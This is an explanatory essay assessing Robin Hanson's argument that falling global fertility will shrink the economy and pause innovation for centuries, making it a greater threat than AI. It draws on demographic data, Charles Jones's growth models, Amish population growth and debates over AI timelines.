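# Robin Hanson's argument that falling fertility is a greater threat than AI

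## What Hanson claims and why birth rates matter to it

The American economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2023 that falling birth rates will shrink the world's population and then its economy, and that a shrinking economy will produce almost no new technology for several centuries. He treats this as the default course of the future. He also thinks artificial intelligence is very unlikely to destroy humanity, so he in effect ranks falling fertility as the greater danger. He disagrees with people who expect AI to overtake human abilities, and perhaps to wipe humanity out, decades before the world's population starts to fall.

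Hanson teaches at George Mason University and writes the blog Overcoming Bias. He previously spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, partly on AI, according to George Mason University's profile *Robin D. Hanson*. In 2008 he debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since become the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. In their collected exchange, they argue over cases such as UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools get so good that it could enter and dominate most industries, and Hanson asks what would convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance. Hanson has never dismissed the idea of machine minds, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by software copies of human brains.

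### Fertility, replacement and momentum

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The replacement rate is the fertility rate that keeps a population constant in the long run, about 2.1 children per woman. It is above 2 because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can become mothers, as the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania explained to the journalist Derek Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* (2026). The total fertility rate is an estimate of how many children today's young women will have. Nobody will know the final number until those women reach about 50, and if they are postponing births rather than forgoing them, the current rate understates it.

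Small differences in the fertility rate compound over generations. The size of each generation relative to its parents' generation is roughly the fertility rate divided by 2.1. At 1.48 children per woman, that ratio is about 0.7, so the population halves every two generations. In the Overcoming Bias post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson counts 30 years to a generation and gets a halving time of 60 years at 1.48 and 30 years at 1.05. For comparison, Fernández-Villaverde puts the United States at about 1.57 and Colombia at 1.1.

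A population starts to shrink only some time after fertility drops below replacement. Demographers call this delay momentum, and Fernández-Villaverde estimates it at 15 to 30 years. A couple with one child has not replaced itself, but the child still adds a person to the total while the grandparents are alive. The large generations of the 1980s and 1990s had their children in the 2010s, and most people born in the 1950s and 1960s are still alive. The total will start to fall as they die. Fernández-Villaverde says the number of children in the world has already been falling since about 2012.

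He believes that global fertility fell below replacement for the first time in 2023 and kept falling in 2024 and 2025. Records from sub-Saharan Africa are poor enough that better data could move the 2023 date by a year in either direction. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reported more cautiously in September that humanity is "likely" below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde expects the world's population to start falling in 2055.

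That date is earlier than the one in the United Nations' middle projection. His path matches the UN's low-fertility scenario almost exactly, and he thinks UN forecasters are slow to cut their numbers because the institution spent decades warning of a population explosion. Their recent record partly supports him. They forecast 350,000 births in South Korea for 2023, and there were 230,000. He says he would have guessed too high as well, since in 2001 he would have expected Colombia's fertility to be 1.7 or 1.8 by now. The 2055 date is one well-informed economist's estimate and is at the early end of the range, but the errors of the past two decades have mostly come from expecting too many births.

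Where fertility falls matters as much to Hanson's argument as when it falls. If only rich countries had few children, workers and inventors from elsewhere could fill the gap and the world economy could keep growing. But Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, reports that most of the recent decline has been in low- and middle-income countries. Guatemala's fertility rate fell from about 3.9 children per woman to below 2 in twenty years. Africa is the last region where high fertility is common, and fertility is falling there too.

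### From rapid growth to a long decline

Hanson was interested in falling fertility before he was alarmed by it. In a November 2010 Overcoming Bias post, *Fertility: The Big Problem*, he used Singapore as an example. Its government had campaigned for smaller families, reached its target of 2.1 children per woman in 1976, and then could not stop the fall. It tried tax breaks for educated mothers and longer maternity leave, but by 2010 the rate was 1.1. Hanson returned to the topic only occasionally over the next decade.

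In the spring of 2023, Hanson was mostly talking about AI. ChatGPT had appeared a few months before, and George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists about a dozen conversations on AI risk between March and May, including a podcast episode titled "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong". His fertility series began on 21 August with the Overcoming Bias post *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. In it, he argues that the pace of innovation depends on the size of the world economy, so a long economic decline would bring innovation close to zero. He calls this long period without much new technology the innovation pause.

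Two days later, in the Overcoming Bias post *16 Fertility Scenarios*, he asked how a decline might end. He started from the usual projections that population will peak at 9 to 11 billion between 2050 and 2090, then worked out the extreme case, in which the decline continues to extinction. Reducing ten billion people to one takes a little over 33 halvings. If fertility stays at 1.4, roughly the average of rich nations, and a generation lasts 25 years, each halving takes about 50 years and humanity dies out in 1,660 years. At a fertility of 1.0, it takes 830 years. Hanson agrees with most people that this is unlikely, because something will revive fertility first. He worries about the centuries before that recovery and about what will cause it.

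Respondents to Hanson's Twitter polls thought the most likely of his sixteen endings was the growth of insular, fertile subcultures such as the Amish and Haredi Jews, which have many children and keep most of them inside the group. Hanson leans the same way. He told the host of The Jim Rutt Show in *Transcript of EP 213* that the Amish in the United States have doubled about every 20 years for a century and number about 300,000. Ten more doublings would make them 300 million. Hanson treats machines mainly as a possible solution to falling fertility. Five of the other endings depend on technology, which he says must arrive before the economy shrinks. These endings include robot nannies, AI that takes over most jobs and leaves parenting as one of the few meaningful human occupations, and the brain emulations from his own book.

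The fullest statement of his change of mind is the Overcoming Bias post *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, dated 13 October 2023. Hanson had often mocked science fiction set centuries ahead in which technology has hardly advanced, and stories in which a small isolated group outdoes the wider world. He now wrote that he had been wrong to mock them. His default forecast had been the standard one among economists, rapid growth in an integrated world. He replaced it with a "several century economic decline and innovation pause starting in ~40 years", which from 2023 means the early 2060s. Population would fall, then rise again through the insular groups, who would lose little by resisting innovation because there would be hardly any. He compared this to the way fertile Christians came to dominate a declining Roman Empire, and expected the new majority to discard many values and inventions that people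 now cherish.

The title comes from his picture of a cruise ship heading for an iceberg while its officers worry about upsetting the bowling tournament. A passenger can stay aboard and try to persuade them, or leave in a lifeboat with a few fanatics. Hanson thinks large enough payments to parents would raise fertility, and that governments could borrow the money. He doubts that elites would compromise on other things they value, such as gender equality, later marriage, long schooling and intensive parenting, to get more births. He also points out that many past societies saw low fertility as a serious problem and nearly all failed to fix it. The post leaves three ways out of the decline, which he calls "off chances". People might develop much longer lives, they might develop human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human work at a competitive cost, or world elites might see the problem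 and solve it.

On 1 January 2024, Hanson estimated that population would peak in about thirty years, close to the date Fernández-Villaverde now gives, and that the world could expect the equivalent of another 50 to 100 years of innovation at the familiar pace. Cheap enough human-level AI would keep the economy growing by replacing the missing people, but Hanson thought it would be "quite a challenge" to build it in time. He added that deliberately slowing AI would make this harder. Those who fear AI want that delay as a safety measure, while Hanson sees it as closing off one of the few ways out of the fertility problem.

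Hanson has continued the argument since, with posts in 2024 on how long the population might fall and whether a society that has lost the habit of innovating could regain it. He has also turned to the causes of falling fertility, especially what he calls cultural drift, the idea that norms change in harmful ways when competition no longer weeds out the bad ones.

### What he has said about the ranking

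In his main posts and interviews on fertility, Hanson never says outright that population decline is a greater threat than AI doom (the extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI systems that people cannot control). He comes closest in the Overcoming Bias index *My Fertility Posts*, where he describes his 2010 post with the words "It was my guess for the world's biggest problem." He had debated Yudkowsky two years before making that guess, so he knew the case for fearing AI and still put fertility first. But the remark does not mention AI, and it describes, in the past tense, a guess he made long before modern AI systems existed.

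The philosopher Agnes Callard nearly made Hanson compare the two threats in *Fertility*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting, recorded around the time the series began. She observed that when people worry about a robot takeover, Hanson tells them that distant problems are hard to work on now and that people can deal with them when they arise. He had told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), that it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk because people would know more later. Yet he was asking Callard to feel the urgency of a catastrophe that was also far off, which raises the question of why he treats the two so differently.

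Hanson denied that he was being inconsistent. He said that in both cases he sketches what happens if nobody does anything unusual, then looks for small actions today that would have a large effect on the outcome. For AI he had found one, insurance against losing one's job to robots. Beyond that, he did not think people could have much effect, or be confident that the effect would be good. For fertility he could name several, such as letting parents fund child-rearing by selling a share of the child's future income. Earlier in the conversation he had also argued against waiting, because any fix that needs new technology has to come before the decline, after which there will be little new technology. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it concerns where effort would do the most good, and someone could accept all of it and still think AI is the more dangerous of the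 two.

Callard asked Hanson whether he thought a worldwide decline over several centuries was more probable than the future in *The Age of Em*. He said yes, and called the decline "kind of inevitable". He said a world war is only a possibility with no date attached, whereas falling fertility is already under way and can be tracked. Callard answered that Thomas Malthus had also projected a visible trend forward, and other factors had intervened. Hanson replied that the trend still deserves attention, just as people plan around their mortgage payments while knowing that events may upset the plan. He had already granted that the lack of any precedent for a worldwide decline was a reason for doubt. The difference between a possible war and a visible trend is real, but it supports a weaker claim than "inevitable". Hanson himself said the decline is pretty sure to happen unless something else weird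 happens first. Human-level AI is the kind of thing he has in mind, so his confidence depends on it not arriving in time.

So ranking falling fertility above AI as a threat is an inference, though a fair one. Hanson treats the decline as the default, gives human-level AI only a small chance of preventing it, and thinks AI doom is very unlikely even if such AI arrives. Someone who holds all three views would worry more about falling fertility than about AI.

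Whether falling fertility is a greater threat than AI depends on how likely each danger is, how bad it would be, and which comes first. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the innovation pause has an 80 percent chance of happening and AI doom a 1 percent chance. AI would still be the greater threat to anyone who thinks extinction is more than 80 times as bad as a few stagnant centuries, and many people would think that, since humanity recovers from stagnation. The order of events also affects the probabilities. If human-level AI arrives before the 2060s, then by Hanson's reasoning machines can keep the economy growing and the pause need not happen, which leaves AI as the remaining danger. If the decline comes first, AI research slows along with all other research, delaying by centuries both the danger from AI and the economic growth it could sustain.

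## From fewer births to a halt in innovation

Fewer births eventually mean fewer people, as a matter of arithmetic. Hanson also argues that fewer people mean a smaller economy, and that a smaller economy almost stops inventing things. These are claims about how economies work, and economists have evidence on both sides.

### Why Hanson expects innovation to stop

In the Overcoming Bias post *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson starts from the view that most economic growth comes from innovation, and little from adding workers or machines. People try the easiest and most profitable ideas first, so the remaining ones are harder, but a richer world with better tools can pursue harder ideas. Apart from rare jumps, growth has been roughly exponential, so Hanson infers that these two effects have roughly cancelled out.

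As the easy ideas are used up, a growing economy can compensate by putting more resources into finding hard ones. In a shrinking economy, those resources would fall every year. Hanson concludes that an economy that has shrunk to some percentage of its peak size will innovate at no more than that percentage of its peak rate.

Hanson also expects a smaller population to lose economies of scale. Many past innovations made each unit cheaper but raised the upfront cost, which is worthwhile only when many buyers share it. Software is an extreme case, because a program costs about as much to write for a thousand users as for a million. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that the price of maintaining software will rise as customers disappear, until some users have to give it up. He also expects people to abandon some cities and crowd into others, as the ancient Greeks did, and shops to offer less variety.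 He grants that smaller generations will inherit more capital per head, suffer less congestion and do less environmental damage, and he thinks the world will probably stay quite rich throughout.

Several of Hanson's readers objected that an economy at half its peak size still invents things, so innovation slows but doesn't halt. Hanson replies that the decline compounds. Once innovation has fallen to a tenth of its peak rate, a century produces only as much of it as a decade did at the peak. With a halving time of 60 years, though, the economy takes about 200 years to shrink that far. The word "halt" is therefore misleading for the early part of Hanson's scenario, even if it fairly describes the later centuries.

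### How much innovation is left

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates how much the world will still invent. He assumes that total innovation depends on total economic output, and that the economy grows exponentially until it suddenly starts shrinking exponentially forever.

Say the economy produces one unit a year at the moment of the switch. If its output then halves every H years, everything it will ever produce adds up to H / ln 2. An economy that instead kept doubling every D years would produce (D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1) over the next T years. Setting the two totals equal gives 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, and therefore

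T = D × log2(1 + H/D)

T is the number of years of ordinary growth that would yield as much innovation as the entire decline. Hanson sets D at 23.9 years, the average doubling time of the world economy since 1980, and places the switch 30 years in the future.

| Children per woman | Halving time (H) | Years' worth of innovation after the switch (T) | Total, with the 30 years before it |
|---|---|---|---|
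| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 | 73 |
| 1.68 | 93 years | 55 | 85 |
| 1.77 | 120 years | 62 | 92 |

The table corrects an error in one of Hanson's figures. He pairs a fertility rate of 1.68 with a halving time of 120 years, which is right only if the replacement rate is 2.0, but his other two pairs use 2.1. At 2.1, a rate of 1.68 makes each generation 80 percent as large as the last, so with his 30-year generations the population halves in about 93 years. This correction lowers the total from 92 years of innovation to 85. The effect is small because T grows only with the logarithm of H. Quadrupling the halving time from 30 to 120 years adds just 34 years of innovation.

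These are years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, and most of it would come early. With a halving time of 60 years, the first 60 years of decline would bring 28 years' worth, the next 60 would bring between 8 and 9, and all the centuries after that would bring about 7.

Which row of the table is realistic depends on how far fertility falls. *Terra Incognita*, a paper that Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University circulated in August 2026, splits the fertility history of 236 countries since 1950 into a component that all countries share and a trend particular to each. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the shared component peaked in 1978, and 219 of the national trends now point down, with none levelling off. In the concluding remarks, which Sawyer forwarded to a mailing list in *New Paper* (2026),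 the two economists guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps near 1.5 in Northern Europe, with only very religious societies sustaining 1.8. If the world average ended up between 1.2 and 1.5, Hanson's formula would give a total of 62 to 74 years.

The date of the peak matters at least as much, since each year of delay adds a full year to the total. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the United Nations' middle projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). If the UN is right, the total in every row of the table increases by about 30 years.

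*Terra Incognita* also supports Hanson's assumption that the decline has no natural floor. Nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1 the way rising prices lead producers to make more of a scarce good. But the abstract names slow growth as the main economic consequence, a milder forecast than Hanson's, and the authors add that AI or a changing mix of populations could alter everything.

### What a standard growth model implies

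Hanson's rule of thumb has a more careful relative in academic economics. The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied what happens to standard models of growth when the population shrinks. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses three relationships:

- Output is Y = A^σ × N, where N is the number of people and A is the stock of knowledge.
- Knowledge grows at the rate α × N^λ × A^(−β).
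- The population N falls at a constant rate η.

Income per person is therefore A^σ. It depends on the total stock of knowledge rather than knowledge per head, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ allows for duplication, since people in a large population often discover the same thing. One of Hanson's readers raised duplication as an objection to his argument. With λ at 0.75, one of the values Jones uses, halving the population cuts the flow of discoveries by about 40 percent instead of 50, which slows the decline in innovation but doesn't prevent it.

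Jones finds that knowledge and income per person level off while the population shrinks towards zero, which he calls the Empty Planet result. If income per person starts out growing at 1 percent a year while the population falls at 1 percent a year, income eventually settles at 2.7 times its present level, provided ideas do not get harder to find. If they get harder to find at the rate that case studies suggest, it settles only 60 to 90 percent above its present level. Inherited capital doesn't sustain growth, because machines and buildings wear out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more, faster than the population is likely to fall.

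The model can also be used to test Hanson's assumption that the economy starts shrinking when the population does. At Jones's starting values, rising income per person at first exactly offsets the falling population, so total output stops growing immediately and then declines. But with income per person growing at 2 percent a year when the population began to fall, the economy in the model would keep growing for another 13 years if ideas became harder to find (λ = 1, β = 3), or 69 years if they did not. Hanson acknowledges that the economy could peak later than population, but his formula leaves out this delay, which could matter more than the choice of halving time.

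Jones distinguishes a small population from a shrinking one. A constant population, even a small one, keeps adding ideas, so living standards rise without limit, though more and more slowly. The distinction bears on Rutt's objection to Hanson that if the population fell from 10 billion to 2 billion over about 150 years, innovation at a fifth of the old pace would merely delay the future by a few generations. Hanson agreed that this would be a delay, but replied that no known process would stop the fall at 2 billion. He said that Greece's population fell a long way from its peak around 300 BC and that fertility did not recover in response.

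How much lower income would be with a shrinking population than with a stable one depends heavily on β. With ideas getting harder to find at the rate Jones takes from the case studies, his equations put income per person after 200 years at about 1.5 times today's level if the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, 1.9 times if it stays constant, and 2.7 times if it grows by 1 percent a year. People would therefore be about a fifth poorer with a shrinking population than with a stable one. If ideas do not get harder to find, the gap is far wider, with income at 2.4 times today's level for the shrinking population and 7.4 times for the stable one. The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore strengthens Hanson's case by making an innovation slowdown more likely, but also weakens it, because a good part of the slowdown would come even if fertility returned to replacement.

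Jones also finds that if society waits too long to adopt the best policy, even that policy leads to the Empty Planet, which supports Hanson's sense of urgency. When parents decide how many children to have, they don't consider the ideas those children might contribute to everyone else. A planner who did would want more births. But as knowledge accumulates and the population shrinks, each extra person's ideas add proportionally less to what the world already knows, so the planner has less reason to want more births. In slides for a Hoover Institution conference, Jones stressed that the work is "not a prediction" but a study of one force, and listed high-fertility groups and idea-producing AI among the things that might counter it.

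### Does innovation really follow the size of the economy?

The nineteenth century looks like a counterexample. In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out that the years from 1820 to 1920 produced the railroad, electricity, refrigeration, radio and the airplane, when the world had 10 to 20 percent of today's population. By his estimate, about half of that century's major innovations came from Britain, whose population was about 0.3 percent of today's world total.

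Alexander instead concludes that science has become harder. He estimates, very roughly, that the world needs ten times as many researchers every century just to keep up the pace. Hanson's theory can accommodate this. In a later addition to his post, he suggests that total innovation so far is proportional to all past economic activity. The economy of 1820 was small, but it could add a large fraction to the total because past activity had been small too. A shrinking economy in 2200 would be adding to a far larger total. The inventors of 1820 also worked in a growing world, so their century shows that small populations can innovate quickly when much is still undiscovered, but it is little evidence about small populations that come after large ones. The Renaissance that followed the Black Death, which a reader raised as an example on Overcoming Bias, is little evidence for the same reason, since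 the plague was a single drop in population and not a decline that continued for centuries.

Alexander's stronger argument is that innovation would slow anyway as science gets harder. If that reduces innovation to 10 percent of its present level by 2100, a 30 percent drop in population would take it down to 7 percent, and he finds it hard to worry about the difference. But his calculation stops in 2100, and he assumed that population would keep rising for most of the century. Hanson is worried about the 2100s and 2200s, when a population that halves every 60 years would shrink by far more than 30 percent.

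A shrinking world could also put a larger share of its people into research. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that for more than fifty years, better education, better use of talent and rising research effort have kept American growth well above its long-run rate. Many talented people around the world still never get the chance to do research. Suppose one worker in a hundred is a researcher today and the population halves every 60 years. Keeping the number of researchers constant would take one worker in ten after 200 years and every worker after 400. Raising the share of researchers could therefore keep innovation going through much of the pause, though discoveries would still come more slowly as they got harder. Hanson is doubtful, because firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success. He also told Rutt that governments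 push innovation partly for fear of falling behind their rivals, and that this fear will fade once nobody is innovating much. His prediction may be right, but it is a guess about politics and doesn't follow from the growth model.

*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) presents the evidence most at odds with Hanson's argument. It finds that over the past seven decades, countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in output per working-age adult, with no loss of total output. Wages followed a similar pattern across local labour markets in the United States. Countries and regions with fewer births also had more patents for labour-saving technology. To separate the effects of age and population size, Acemoglu and colleagues compared countries that suffered different losses in the Second World War, and concluded that a scarcity of young people drives the results.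 They argue that firms invent machines when young workers are hard to find.

If that response holds in future, output will fall more slowly than population, and Hanson's use of population as a stand-in for the economy is too pessimistic. But these countries had few births while the world's population was growing fast, and they could adopt ideas from everywhere else. Jones argues that a country's long-run living standards depend on the total population of all the countries producing ideas. When all of them shrink together, they have no outside source of ideas. The study is therefore good evidence against expecting trouble in any one ageing country, but much weaker evidence about the world as a whole.

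### How the pause would end

Hanson expects insular, fertile subcultures to end the decline, and his main example is the Amish. To reach the 300 million he mentions, they would have to keep doubling about every 20 years for two centuries.

The doubling time is well supported. Steve Nolt, who directs the Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies in Pennsylvania, told WYSU (2024) that Amish families have six or seven children on average and that nearly 90 percent of them join the church. So almost six children per couple stay in the group, about 2.8 times replacement. With 30-year generations, that implies doubling every 20 years. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, complained that writers often repeat a doubling time without saying where it comes from. But *How Do I Count Thee?*, a study that counted settlements, households, church districts and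 ordained men separately, found that most of these counts doubled at similar rates. By 2025 there were 411,060 Amish, according to Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000*, and more than 99 percent of the growth came from births within the group. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile, 2026* (2026) counts only groups that travel by horse and buggy, so people who move to a car-driving Amish church drop out of the figures.

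If the rest of the world peaks at 9 billion in 2056 and then halves every 60 years, while the Amish keep doubling every 20, the two populations would meet around 2250 at just under a billion each. The Amish would reach 9 billion about 65 years later. Hanson thinks innovation would not fully recover until the economy had regained its old size, so on these rough assumptions the pause in innovation would last roughly 250 years. Growth among Haredi Jews would shorten it.

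The result depends on a growth rate holding for ten generations, and so far it has held well. Shetler and Anderson (2025), in *Neighbors' social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, report six to eight births per family over the past century and, since the 1950s, retention of between 80 and nearly 100 percent, depending on the group. They expect close to a million Amish by 2050, but note that a modest decline in fertility may have begun. Farming families and stricter churches tend to have more children, and farmers are now a minority among the Amish. If the average fell to four children and retention to 80 percent, the group would still grow, but it would double only about every 50 years, and the result would take five centuries instead of Hanson's two.

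Hanson once had doubts about this scenario. In an earlier Overcoming Bias post, he wrote that so many young people leave groups such as the Amish and Mormons that it was not obvious the groups could sustain net growth. Retention figures since then resolve that doubt for the Amish, but both family size and retention have fallen among American Mormons and evangelical Protestants. Hanson told Rutt that many people have tried to found unusual communities, but very few have produced one that is both insular and fertile. He thinks some group with these traits will probably succeed, though he doesn't claim to know which.

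He thinks insularity is the harder of the two traits to achieve. The Amish accept many machines but reject cars and restrict phones, because these bring members into contact with outsiders. Shetler and Anderson also describe rural enclaves where neighbours reinforce the expectation of large families. However, their data on 5,706 households in Holmes County, Ohio, show that the effect of living near church leaders varies with age and denomination. Enclaves are easier to maintain at 400,000 people than at 40 million. Hanson worries that the majority will become less tolerant as such groups grow, and points to Israel, where the Haredim have reached about an eighth of the population and their exemption from military service has become a political dispute. Hanson thinks the American court rulings that protect the Amish could easily have gone the other way.

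Even a complete demographic recovery might not restart innovation. Hanson says religious cultures generally innovate little. The Amish find it hard to keep members who train as doctors, because the training takes place outside the community, and they would have the same difficulty with engineers and scientists. Hanson hopes for groups that never question family size but experiment freely with technology. He notes that many people in the past have combined unquestioned beliefs with technical invention, but he knows of no reliable way to create such a group.

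## Whether advanced AI arrives before the decline

Hanson predicts centuries of stagnation and then a recovery led by the Amish, which would happen only if people remained the main source of new ideas. He accepts this condition, and has granted on Overcoming Bias that cheap human-level AI would keep the economy growing. So he is also predicting that such AI will not arrive before the decline.

That deadline is better measured in progress than in calendar years. Hanson expected the equivalent of 58 to 92 more years of innovation at the familiar pace, and human-level AI would have to be developed within that amount. His formula also shows what would happen if AI arrived late. The table uses his middle case, in which the economy grows until 2054 and then halves every 60 years, and assumes that AI advances in step with overall innovation.

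| Ordinary progress still needed in 2024 | Arrival if the economy keeps growing | Arrival if the economy shrinks from 2054 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 2074 | 2086 |
| 60 years | 2084 | 2123 |
| 70 years | 2094 | 2232 |
| 75 years | 2099 | Not until the economy recovers |

If AI was 50 years of ordinary progress away in 2024, the decline delays it by 12 years, and if it was 70 years away, by well over a century. Hanson's forecast therefore depends on AI being at least about 60 years of ordinary progress away, but not on a precise view of when it will arrive.

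### Why Hanson expected AI to be late

Hanson judges progress in AI by how many jobs machines take over. In an older post quoted in Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate*, he wrote that each boom in automation brings loud predictions that machines will soon put everyone out of work, while machines keep displacing workers at a slow and fairly steady rate.

When AI Impacts interviewed Hanson in 2019, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, contrasted this with AI researchers' estimates of about 50 years, and thought the difference explained much of Hanson's disagreement with people who worry about AI risk.

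His long estimate came partly from his view of innovation. He told AI Impacts that progress is rarely "lumpy", meaning that most of it comes from many small improvements rather than a few large jumps. Citations in academic fields, for example, are not concentrated on a handful of breakthrough papers. He sees intelligence similarly, as largely the ability to do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. If that is right, nobody will reach human-level AI through one clever discovery, and people will see it coming. He also guessed, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, that software copies of human brains were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

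In July 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, and still said that human-level AI could take a hundred years. That is longer than his 58-to-92-year range, so AI would arrive too late. But if population peaks in the 2080s, as the United Nations projects, the range becomes 88 to 122 years. A century of progress would then fit, and there might be no long pause, unless fertility fell close to one child per woman.

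### A rival measure of progress

Shapira thinks Hanson is using the wrong measure. He prefers to track what he calls optimization power, the ability to pick actions that bring about a chosen goal. He looks at both its breadth, or how many kinds of task AI can handle, and its depth, or how well it handles each one. *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, his written analysis of the exchange, uses self-driving cars as an example. By 2024 they could drive around the San Francisco Bay Area, by his account about ten times more safely than people, although few drivers had lost their jobs. Someone counting jobs would have seen almost no sign that a hard problem had been largely solved.

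He also argued that job figures would give warning too late. In his analogy, tigers that noticed the Industrial Revolution would have had a few decades to respond, but they could respond only by evolving, which takes hundreds of thousands of years. The comparison exaggerates, because people can respond much faster. Still, the delay is a real weakness in Hanson's measure, because employment changes only after a technology works, firms have bought it and managers have reorganised around it.

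AI's performance on tests can also overstate how close it is to automating work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) criticises the standard practice of predicting automation from benchmarks, even elaborate ones built from realistic work tasks. A test needs a clear question and a way to mark the answer, and much ordinary work has neither.

### What happened in 2026

By Shapira's measure, progress since the debate has been very fast. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, models can now complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional a full day, and they are improving faster than researchers can measure. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, "slop". Two months later he called them "alien tools". This is better evidence of depth than of breadth, because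 software is a single field and a computer can check much of the work in it.

The economic evidence is more mixed. Customers are paying for AI, and 80,000 Hours reports that revenue at the AI company Anthropic was growing at an annualised rate of 8,400 percent, which no company could sustain for long. But a firm that buys AI may not have replaced anybody with it, and the evidence on whole jobs looks much closer to Hanson's prediction. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects. That figure predates much of the year's progress, but it shows that AI can do far better on well-defined tasks than on whole jobs.

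Work by the AI evaluator METR had suggested that models go from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. The MIT team examined thousands of tasks from across the American economy and found that success rates rose steadily instead, as HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) describes. So Hanson may well have been right that progress is not lumpy, but he was wrong to expect smooth progress to be slow.

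A slow start in replacing workers also matters less if the deadline is in the 2050s than if it is in 2030. Suppose AI now does 1 percent of all work. To do nearly all of it by 2055, AI would have to double its share about every four and a half years. At that rate, it would still be doing less than a tenth of the work in 2039. Job figures from 2026 can't show whether AI is on that path or on one where it stalls. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, economists and AI forecasters mostly agree about the first few years of partial automation, but disagree about whether AI will then remain a tool that helps workers or keep improving until it can do essentially all of their work.

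Hanson also forecasts a pause in innovation, but innovation could recover before AI replaces most workers. In Jones's growth model, population matters because people produce ideas. If machines can do research, new ideas can keep coming as the population shrinks, even while people still do most other jobs. The pause therefore depends more on how well AI can do research than on how many ordinary jobs it takes. Hanson could fairly answer that most innovation happens outside laboratories, in small improvements that firms discover by doing their work. But for his pause to happen, AI would have to remain unable to make most of these improvements for another half-century or more.

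Advanced AI now looks likely to arrive before the world's population starts to decline. 80,000 Hours describes a broad shift towards shorter forecasts, soon after many experts had lengthened theirs. It also gives four reasons why long timelines remain possible, and nobody can rule out a stall in AI progress. Even so, AI could take three times as long as the more enthusiastic forecasters expect and still arrive before the population peaks.

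### What early AI does to the fertility forecast

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz publishes weekly posts on AI and an occasional series on birth rates. He shares much of Hanson's worry about births. In *Fertility Roundup 3* he recommended reading Hanson's fertility posts in order, and agreed with him that even crude payments to parents would bring a positive return. In *Fertility Roundup #4* he estimated that such payments would cost about $300,000 for each additional American birth. Hanson had also suggested giving insular, Amish-like cultures more respect because they are on course to win, but Mowshowitz objected to deferring to anyone in advance. He thought other people could build close communities and raise independent children as these groups do, without isolating themselves.

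Mowshowitz fairly clearly expects AI to become the pressing problem first. He wrote in *Fertility Roundup 3* that if AI transforms everything, for better or worse, questions about current fertility levels become "moot either way". In *Fertility Roundup 5* he found it "so weird, in the age of AI" that anyone would call the decline of fertility and of couples the century's greatest challenge. He was not replying to Hanson there, and he does not directly compare the innovation pause with AI doom in any of these roundups, but his view of the order implies that he would rank AI first. Scott Alexander takes a similar view of fertility, writing on Astral Codex Ten that underpopulation is not at the top of any list of things to worry about.

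Mowshowitz still thinks falling births deserve attention. The trustees of the American Social Security system assume that fertility will climb back to 1.9 by 2040, which he called a "completely insane" baseline. He worries little about the pension fund, because he expects AI to change its finances, but he fears that governments will use such forecasts as an excuse for doing nothing. He grants that 2100 will look very different whatever happens with AI, but he wants an honest projection of the world without it, since there is no reason to assume that technology or culture will change in a helpful direction. This approach is sensible, because someone who gives AI a 90 percent chance of arriving before the decline still has a reason to prepare for the other 10 percent, especially if raising fertility takes decades.

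In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner doubts that anyone can forecast fertility beyond a certain point. He sets out three possibilities: AI progress might slow sharply, it might produce billions of robots with human-level ability, or it might lead to a superintelligence whose effects he can't imagine. Even in the second case, he has no idea which way fertility would go. People might live like billionaires without working, and have so many amusements that fertility falls further. Or they might find that large families give their lives meaning, with machines doing the tedious parts of raising children. Sumner leans towards thinking that superintelligence will not come soon.

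He has seen confident population forecasts fail before. As a boy he heard Paul Ehrlich, the author of *The Population Bomb*, predict disaster in a lecture. He points out that China's birth rate was plunging before the one-child policy began in 1980 and rose for a time afterwards, so someone who saw only the graph might think the policy was meant to encourage births. But he can't find a logical flaw in today's pessimism about fertility, and his argument applies only if AI becomes the dominant force in the economy.

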